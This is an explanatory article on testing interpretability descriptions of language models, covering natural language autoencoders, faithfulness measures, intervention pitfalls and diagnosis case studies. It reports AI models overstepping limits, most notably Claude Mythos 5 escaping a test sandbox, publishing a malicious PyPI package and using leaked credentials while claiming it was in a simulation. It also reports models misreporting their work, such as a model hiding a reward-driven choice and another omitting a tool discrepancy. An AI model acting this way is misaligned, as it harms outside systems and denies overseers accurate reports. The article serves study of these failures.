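Dingeto found similar codes in an artificial setting, where a program filled in the blanks of a fixed story or marketplace template, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. To show that this was a private convention, Dingeto swapped in a separately trained reconstructor. The share of claims in the affected blanks that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, although it still depended on the true claims elsewhere. Dingeto didn't find such codes in the released NLA, whose errors seemed to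 come from details missing from the activation.

### Does a good reconstruction make an explanation true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction of an activation from a text shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. They imagine an explanation with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. In that case, someone could delete the second, or replace it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, and the score would stay about the same. Even if such a change did alter the reconstruction, the score would depend on whether it moved closer to the original activation, which may have nothing to do with whether the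 claim is true.

One of Anthropic's experiments seems to count against this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The effect was too noisy for checking single claims, but it suggests that the reconstruction score rewards truth to some extent. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score could instead reward closeness to the text's topic, since true claims are usually the closest. As their explanation predicts, deleting a false claim related to the topic did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text. The experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the claims a developer would want an NLA for.

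Their paper is philosophical and contains no experiments, but Denamganaï tested a similar idea. The reconstructor converted competing explanations into activations, and the winner was the explanation whose activation was closest in direction to the real one. The verbalizer's explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. A language model then altered single claims in it, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of comparisons against these altered versions. With just 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

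Before any edits, the reconstruction was about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Making one claim false increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A reworded true explanation could therefore score worse than the original explanation with one claim made false.

Denamganaï's test assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation was true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same target model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, there is no reason changing it to "copyright" should lower the score. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

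Dingeto's audit doesn't need this assumption, because it tests only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Even so, the unaltered explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would still be below 10%.

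Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï describes. They gave one NLA the usual warm start and another a warm start on deliberately implausible claims. After full training, their FVEs were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. But a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. The judge may have been too strict, but that wouldn't explain why explanations of such different quality allowed almost equally good reconstruction.

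Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this, including that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They support NLAs partly with other evidence, such as broad agreement with sparse autoencoder features and experiments in which editing an explanation changed the model's behaviour accordingly. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then checking these by independent methods. Anthropic gives the same advice in its announcement, but also calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and promises in the subtitle to turn "Claude's thoughts into text".

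Šekrst and Geld agree that hypotheses need independent checks, but think this advice fails in the most important cases. If a model is hiding an objective, a developer may have no other record of it to compare with the explanation. This difficulty is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because the developer can still intervene on the activation and see whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts.

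### Proposed remedies

Šekrst and Geld want developers to separate the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does, and to treat the second part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. Developers should also publish the error rate for claims they can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims they can't. To screen a claim, someone could edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. This check takes little effort, but Dingeto's audit suggests that most specific claims would fail it.

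Denamganaï proposes also rewarding the NLA during training for ranking true explanations above closely matched false ones. Nobody has tried this yet. It would require explanations already known to be true or false, which are easy to make for claims about a text but much harder for claims about a model's intentions. Denamganaï suggests creating a known internal state, for example by adding a chosen direction to the activations.

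Lek and colleagues built and tested an alternative, Flow-NLA, which changes the reconstructor's task. They start from the problem that the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal, which rules out half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length one does better in either case, so the explanation earns no reward.

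In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify (1, 0) as the original. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help the reconstructor remove noise across many noise levels.

The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

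| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful as the standard ones for answering questions about the text. They also had fewer writing defects, such as repetition and contradictions. But most of their claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues say the new reward doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the model's mechanism.

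Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims on which the reconstruction depended. The reward went up, but mainly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and the separate audit found no improvement. Dingeto then turned to the target model. The method, called RECAP, trains small classifiers alongside it to read chosen content from its activations:

loss = (usual next-token loss) + w × (classifiers' error)

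The weight w sets how much the classifiers' error counts. To reduce that error, the target model has to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. In the artificial setting, new NLAs for models trained this way described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. About 45% of the words that the verbalizer listed as being in the text were there, compared with 6% without RECAP.

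A new probe on the same activations was more reliable than the verbalizer's text. It ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also used a program to insert false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. These words lowered the score about 87% less than false claims usually do, but the probe still ranked the true claims higher 95% of the time. In this test, the probe did no better than chance on the model trained without RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends using the verbalizer to generate claims and a probe to check them.

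RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless the developer maintains it. As with any probe, finding the content doesn't show that the model uses it. RECAP also covers only content that somebody chose in advance, so it loses much of an NLA's advantage over a probe.

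## Testing whether a description is true of the model

The most direct way to test a description of a model's internals is to intervene on them. Researchers can also compare the model with a randomized copy, use the description to predict new behaviour, or check it against another method. A false description can pass any one of these four tests.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The loan model, with score = 2·h1 − 3·h2, is simple enough to illustrate the three main kinds of intervention. The two applicants scored 6 and 3 because only the second had the postcode flag, h2, set to 1.

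- **Ablation** removes an internal value, usually by replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs. Setting the second applicant's h2 to zero raises the score from 3 to 6.
- **Patching** replaces an internal value with the one the model computed for another input. Copying the first applicant's h2 into the second applicant's run also gives 6.
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount along a chosen direction. Adding 0.5 to the first applicant's h2 lowers the score from 6 to 4.5.

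Ablation shows whether the model's output on a given input depends on a value. Patching shows whether that value accounts for the difference between the model's outputs on two inputs. Steering shows that moving the activations along a direction can change the output, though they may never move that way without intervention.

The result of an intervention can depend on details such as the replacement value. If half of all applicants live in listed postcodes, the average h2 is 0.5, and replacing the second applicant's h2 with this average gives a score of 4.5, whereas replacing it with zero gives 6. Both scores are valid, because setting h2 to zero gives the score of someone from an unlisted postcode, while using the average gives something like the score of someone whose postcode the lender doesn't know.

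A model may use a part even if ablating that part changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that when researchers remove one pathway, another can compensate. Suppose a model answers correctly as long as either of two parts, A or B, is working. Removing either one alone has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for a pattern of results instead of a single one. Patching the parts that a description identifies should restore the behaviour, ablating them should destroy it, and replacing them with something simpler should preserve it. These results should also hold on examples that the researchers did not use to find the parts.

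### The faithfulness ratio

Many descriptions say that a small set of parts, a circuit, produces some behaviour. To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for, researchers ablate everything else and compute:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as how far the right token's raw score exceeds the wrong one's. M is the full model, C is the described part alone, and 0 is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the right token leads by 4.0 in the full model, by 3.3 with only the circuit working, and by 0.5 with everything ablated:

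(3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The circuit therefore recovers 80% of the behaviour. The formula subtracts 0.5 because that much of the lead exists without the circuit. The ratio can also go above 1 if the circuit leaves out a part that normally reduces the right token's lead. For example, m(C) might be 4.35, which gives a ratio of 1.1. This is a mismatch with the full model, as 0.9 would be.

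A high ratio shows that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but other parts may be enough too. In the model that needs only A or B, A alone scores 1, and so does B alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a stricter criterion, completeness, that would catch this. For every subset K of the circuit, researchers remove K from both the circuit and the full model, and the remaining behaviour F should be nearly the same:

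|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at once. For example, either of two components, A and B, may be enough for the model to do a task. A circuit containing only A is incomplete, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still works because of B. Adding B makes the circuit complete but no longer minimal, because B is unnecessary while A is there.

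Two other common measures can conflict in the same way. Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour survives when researchers keep only the circuit, and comprehensiveness is how much disappears when they remove it. A does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. In a model that needs both A and B, the results for A would be reversed.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for circuits that work out which of two people received something. The search found an acceptable circuit in 99.7% of its configurations when the measure was comprehensiveness, but in only 22% when it was sufficiency. Mahale also cites earlier work in which faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablated the rest of the model. A score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the measure and the ablation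 method are reported with it.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) allow an unusual kind of intervention, because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test two explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations:

1. They edited the explanation and left the rest of its wording alone.
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other: Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original.
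3. They added this difference to the model's real activation h, rescaled to a chosen strength α: h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖, where ‖·‖ is a vector's length.

Their first test used the couplet about the carrot, where the explanation at the line break suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then steered the model only at the line break. At α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But only about half the attempts worked, and some produced odd lines, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

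This result shows that the edited part of the explanation had some connection to what the model wrote next, but not that the model had a plan. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse". The test also provides little evidence about the rest of the explanation, because the subtraction removes much of what the two texts share. For example, the false quotation about a white jacket was in both versions, and the steering could have worked just as well with it there.

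Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a more direct version of the test, replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text instead of adding the difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 they may have intervened at the wrong layer, or that the plan may be spread over several positions.

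The other test avoided the problem of the word "mouse". A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. According to the NLA's explanations, the model represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting differences, and steered the model with the average at that position.

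The model then gave odd numbers much more often. General disruption is an unlikely cause, because steering with a random vector had less effect and the model never gave a non-numeric answer. The edit replaced only the word for the reward, so it didn't supply the answer. This is better evidence that the activation carried information about the reward and that the model used that information to choose a number.

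Steering towards "penalty" might instead have made the model more obedient in general, and so more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. Researchers could check this by having the user ask for any number. If the steering had made the model treat even numbers as penalised, the model should still favour odd ones. The behaviour itself also changed with small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that it doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

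### Interventions that create unnatural states

Large changes to a model's internals can put it into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. In the rhyme experiment, the vector added at a strength of 0.5 was half as long as the activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments have multiplied feature values by up to 15.

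Patching can also produce unnatural activations when each individual value is normal. Suppose a model's activations for some class of inputs always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then possible. If a researcher patches the second number from (0, 1) into (1, 0), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally for those inputs. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patching of this kind must produce unnatural activations if the region of natural activations has nearly any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such shifts in real networks with three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

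An unnatural activation is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to the unusual part. It becomes a problem if it switches on a unit that is normally off. Suppose the loan model also computes a value k, which affects the score only through a unit that computes max(0, k − 10). The last layer multiplies that unit's output by 5 and adds it to the score. For real applicants k never exceeds 4, so the unit's output is always zero. A researcher who sets k to 12 will see the score rise by 10 and conclude that the model uses k, although k has never affected a real applicant's score.

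In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built this situation into four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They added hidden pathways that stayed off on every test prompt but could switch on during an intervention. They could tell which successful interventions had depended on these pathways by turning them off again.

One safeguard is to check how far an intervention moves the activation from normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3. The changed activations stayed within the natural range for direction and length, and equally large shifts at a neighbouring position had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. These results make it unlikely that the intervention changed stated confidence just by disrupting the model in general.

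But Liu and Chen found that distance from normal activations is a poor way to detect hidden pathways. On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for detecting successes that relied on a planted pathway. Random guessing gives 0.5, so these successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were.

The paper's own check reruns the intervention while holding each neuron later in the network within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. The answer weakens or disappears if it depended on a neuron going outside that range. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUCs from 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant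 that also checks combinations did better in some of these cases but not all.

Methods that search for a direction to intervene on are especially vulnerable, because the search selects for whatever produces the desired answer. On the he-or-she task, 81–100% of the successes from one such search ran mostly through planted pathways of the more visible kinds. The problem seems much rarer in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but the researchers had deliberately kept that search away from the genuine signal. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the check can miss pathways that keep neurons within their normal range.

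### Comparison with a randomized model

If a method gives the same description after the model's weights are randomized, the description can't depend on anything the model learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly had the most effect on a model's output. Some maps still looked plausible after they randomized the weights.

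*The Dead Salmons* is named after a similar failure in neuroscience, where standard methods found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon's brain. The paper applies a randomization check to probes on BERT, a 2018 language model. Probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing at every layer. But their results at each layer were statistically indistinguishable from those of probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

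The test computes the chance of a result at least this good if training had made no difference:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

If none of the 100 copies matches the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 20 do, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, which is weak evidence that training mattered.

A probe can score well on a randomized network because the network still passes along information about its input. "Terrible" and "wonderful" produce different numbers even when the weights are random, and a probe can learn to use the difference. The probes' accuracy on BERT is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to represent sentiment, though the result doesn't show that the model ignores it. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, probes were more accurate on the model's middle layers than on the randomized copies.

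This check catches descriptions that would fit almost any network. Passing it shows that a description depends on training, but the description could still be wrong about what the model learned.

### Predicting what the model will do

A true description should help someone predict the model's behaviour on inputs they haven't seen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this by asking other language models to predict a model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer:

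gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25% of the possible improvement (0.05/0.20). Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. However, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, so four men died instead of four women, and it explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

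The study tested the models' own explanations of their answers and did not directly test descriptions of internals, but the same test works for those too. OpenAI's researchers used a version of it when they correctly predicted, from their description of a bracket-counting circuit, that the model would fail on long lists.

The choice of new inputs matters more than their number. The renting rule matched every past loan applicant's score, and only cases unlike those in the lender's records could show that it was wrong. A description that predicts every answer may still be wrong about the steps the model takes to reach them, since prediction tests only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness.

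### When methods agree or disagree

Agreement between methods is most useful when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A probe and a sparse autoencoder might both find the postcode in h2 even if the model never uses it. A third method that reads the same activation wouldn't help, but an ablation would, because it tests whether the model uses the postcode.

NLA explanations generally agree with sparse autoencoder features, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the features are often broader than the explanations' claims. For example, a "rabbit" feature is stronger evidence that an activation is about rabbits than that the model plans to end a line with the word "rabbit".

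A more informative check used a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question. It also showed that the model drew on both answers, but more strongly on its own. Because the two methods work very differently, they are less likely to make the same error.

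Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For example, a probe may find information that an ablation shows the model doesn't need. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single measure is enough for every task. A developer still has to decide which result answers their question, and for a repair that is usually the result of an intervention such as ablation.

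### Different descriptions that pass the same test

Descriptions that differ only in their level of detail can all be true. For example, "the postcode lowered the score by three points" and "the model multiplied h2 by −3" are both true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that changing the level of detail always allows more than one valid interpretation. Descriptions are a serious problem when they contradict each other at the same level of detail and the evidence can't show which is true.

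Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, such as:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

When both inputs are 1, the two bracketed steps are both 1 in the first method and both 0 in the second. Both methods still give the correct final answer, 0.

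The researchers found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its neurons' activations. The researchers then started instead from two candidate methods and looked for neurons that behaved like each method's intermediate steps when intervened on. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both methods. Even a perfect score on an intervention test therefore couldn't establish which method the network used.

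The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. It fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, possibly because the network had less spare capacity, but it fell only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models, which are far larger than these networks. They add that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

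Mahale's experiment suggests that it doesn't disappear in GPT-2 small, although the experiment tests something slightly different. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the ablation method and the measure of success, using only options from published software. A program then turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many parts were involved. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

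That figure overstates the disagreement about where the behaviour is. Some of the statements differed only in the circuit's size, and just over half the circuits came from analyses that used comprehensiveness. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same size differed 38.2% of the time, so the analyses had found something real. But the study covers one small model and one task.

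Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. One could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets someone control it. This is reasonable if a developer only wants to steer the model, but a repair can require more. Suppose a model discriminates by postcode through either of two pathways, A or B. "A causes it" and "B causes it" would each pass a test of whether that pathway is enough to produce the fault, but a developer who accepted the first and deleted only A would leave the fault in place. *The Dead Salmons* recommends more targeted interventions when several pathways can each produce the same behaviour. Here, the developer would have to remove A and B together for the discrimination to stop.

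## Tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it

A developer who wanted to repair the loan model properly would work through these steps:

1. Reproduce the failure, by submitting the same form with two postcodes until the three-point gap appears every time.
2. Read the internals, and notice that h2 is 1 for the lower score.
3. Form a hypothesis, such as "the model takes three points off for listed postcodes".
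4. Test it independently, by setting h2 to zero and running the form again.
5. Find out how the model came to work this way. The lender's past staff may have marked down people from those postcodes.
6. Repair the model, either by setting the −3 to zero or by correcting the records and training again.
7. Retest it on new forms, including some that have nothing to do with postcodes, in case the repair broke something else.

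The −3 causes the low score, and the old records caused the −3. Someone who finds only the −3 can repair this model, but the next model trained on the same records will have the same fault. With language models, developers often can't complete every step. They may have a convincing diagnosis but no proof of where the fault came from, or a repair that works for reasons they don't fully understand.

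### English prompts answered in Russian

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder (NLA) over one such conversation, in which the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch.

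The researchers then took five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and almost never named other foreign languages. This comparison matters because NLAs confabulate, and a verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would have named the wrong ones too.

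According to the explanations, the model was fixated on the idea that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. Little in the prompts supported this, so the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. If someone translates a Russian prompt into English but forgets to translate the answer, a model can learn to predict the Russian answer only from small oddities in the English. After training on enough such pairs, it might start finding those oddities in everyone's English. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

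Finding the mismatched pairs in the training data is good evidence that they caused the switching, but the direct test would be to train again without them and see whether it stops. Anthropic says in its announcement of the method that the data caused the behaviour, while the research paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. Anyone who saw the model answer English prompts in Russian could also have looked for the pairs more simply, by running a language detector over the training set and listing the English prompts with Russian answers. The NLA gave the researchers a specific reason to search the data, but the case can't show how long they would have taken to find the pairs without it.

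### Why the model reported 491

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one such case, the rigged calculator described earlier, the model gave the correct sum, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. The system prompt included a statement that users couldn't see tool outputs, but also an instruction to report results accurately.

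The right repair depends on whether the model misread the tool's output, relied on its own arithmetic, or set out to mislead the user. The NLA's explanations and the attribution graph both pointed to arithmetic the model had done before it used the tool. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the answer and had not planned to deceive.

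The graph provides no evidence about whether the model intended to deceive. The conclusion that the model did not intend to is based on a theme not appearing in the explanations of earlier tokens, which is weak evidence because the method can miss things.

Even so, the diagnosis helps to rule out a bad repair. Training the model to copy whatever a tool returns would have made it report the wrong answer, 492. The fault is that the model did not report the disagreement. A good retest would therefore include cases where the tool is wrong and cases where the tool is right but the model's own arithmetic is wrong.

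### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning can cause failures that don't resemble the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without disclosing them. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on their main set.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had risen most. A feature's activity can rise without affecting the model's answers, so they also steered the model with each candidate. The feature with the most influence, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally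 dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a type of character the model could already imitate, as well as teaching it to write bad code.

Their simplest repair was to fine-tune the insecure-code model on secure code, and 120 examples were enough to reduce the measured rate of misaligned answers to zero. The repair didn't use the feature, so a developer who had never looked inside the model could have tried it.

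Comparing a model before and after training requires both versions, and it ranks features by how much they changed instead of how much they mattered. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) takes a good and a bad completion of the same prompt and estimates what each feature contributed to each of them:

attribution = (feature's activation) × (change in the completion's log probability per unit of the feature)

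Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "formal tone" feature has an activation of 5 on the bad completion, but changing it would not alter the completion's probability. Its attribution is 5 × 0 = 0, like that of a postcode flag with a weight of zero. Another feature has an activation of only 2, but each unit adds 0.6, so its attribution is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If it contributes just 0.1 to the good completion, the difference of 1.1 makes it the more likely cause of the failure.

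OpenAI applied this to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and to a case in which a model endorsed users' mistaken beliefs. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both. This suggests that two apparently different faults may share a mechanism, but it doesn't show which training examples a developer should remove.

### When Claude broke into real systems

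In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September covers four incidents. In each, the model was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's July report had largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September the company thought it should not have made such strong claims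 about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed the questions that transcripts left open, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. Much of the progress on these questions came from experiments that anyone able to run the model could do. In one, researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The model's written reasoning during the incident had clearly stated this in about 1% of cases.

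They also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript with the evidence edited. When they added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Its stated belief in a simulation was therefore probably not why it continued. An unambiguous line saying that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

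Anthropic then compared the model's words with its activations using an NLA and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text.

- Of 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA explanations suggesting that it was real, with no such doubt in the surrounding text.
- The template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.
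- When the researchers interrupted the model to ask about harm and it said there was none, the NLA repeatedly described 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) as rationalization.

Anthropic reasonably calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The difference on the template lens is small. The 19% would be more informative if compared with how often the same NLA describes things as "real" when the model is in an actual simulation. Some of the explanations mentioned a real payment page or a real database, but these may describe the tool's output rather than a belief that contradicted the written reasoning. Anthropic also points out that "building a justification for continuing" might just describe an answer that argued for continuing.

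The results for an unreleased research model are a little stronger because they include a comparison. The model had broken into another company's system after its own target shut down. In 210 answers, it said it wouldn't attack a real target but continued its task. Ten of these answers showed a stable rationalization signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. With only 10 cases, the difference could be small.

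Legislators have also asked for evidence beyond the transcripts. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way past its own correct conclusion. Anthropic had already been asked to rule out this possibility in an earlier question about "non-transcript evidence". The NLA results don't rule it out and, if anything, make it slightly more likely. But Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

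### Looking for the cause in training

None of this explained why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did, so Anthropic searched the model's reinforcement learning records and found mild versions of the behaviour in a few percent of training episodes. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic found no single root cause. The episodes look like a plausible source, but the behaviour became less common as training went on.

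Anthropic did find a decision it regrets, its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of them with tasks designed to teach boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. To test the effect of such tasks, researchers later took a checkpoint from the middle of training and continued training it with more of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least biased reasoning, the checkpoint had scored about 5.2. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1, and the version trained with more of the tasks scored 2.8.

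This is reasonable evidence that the tasks help, but it doesn't show that leaving them out caused the break-in. Similarly, raising the second applicant's score by three points in some other way wouldn't show why it had been low.

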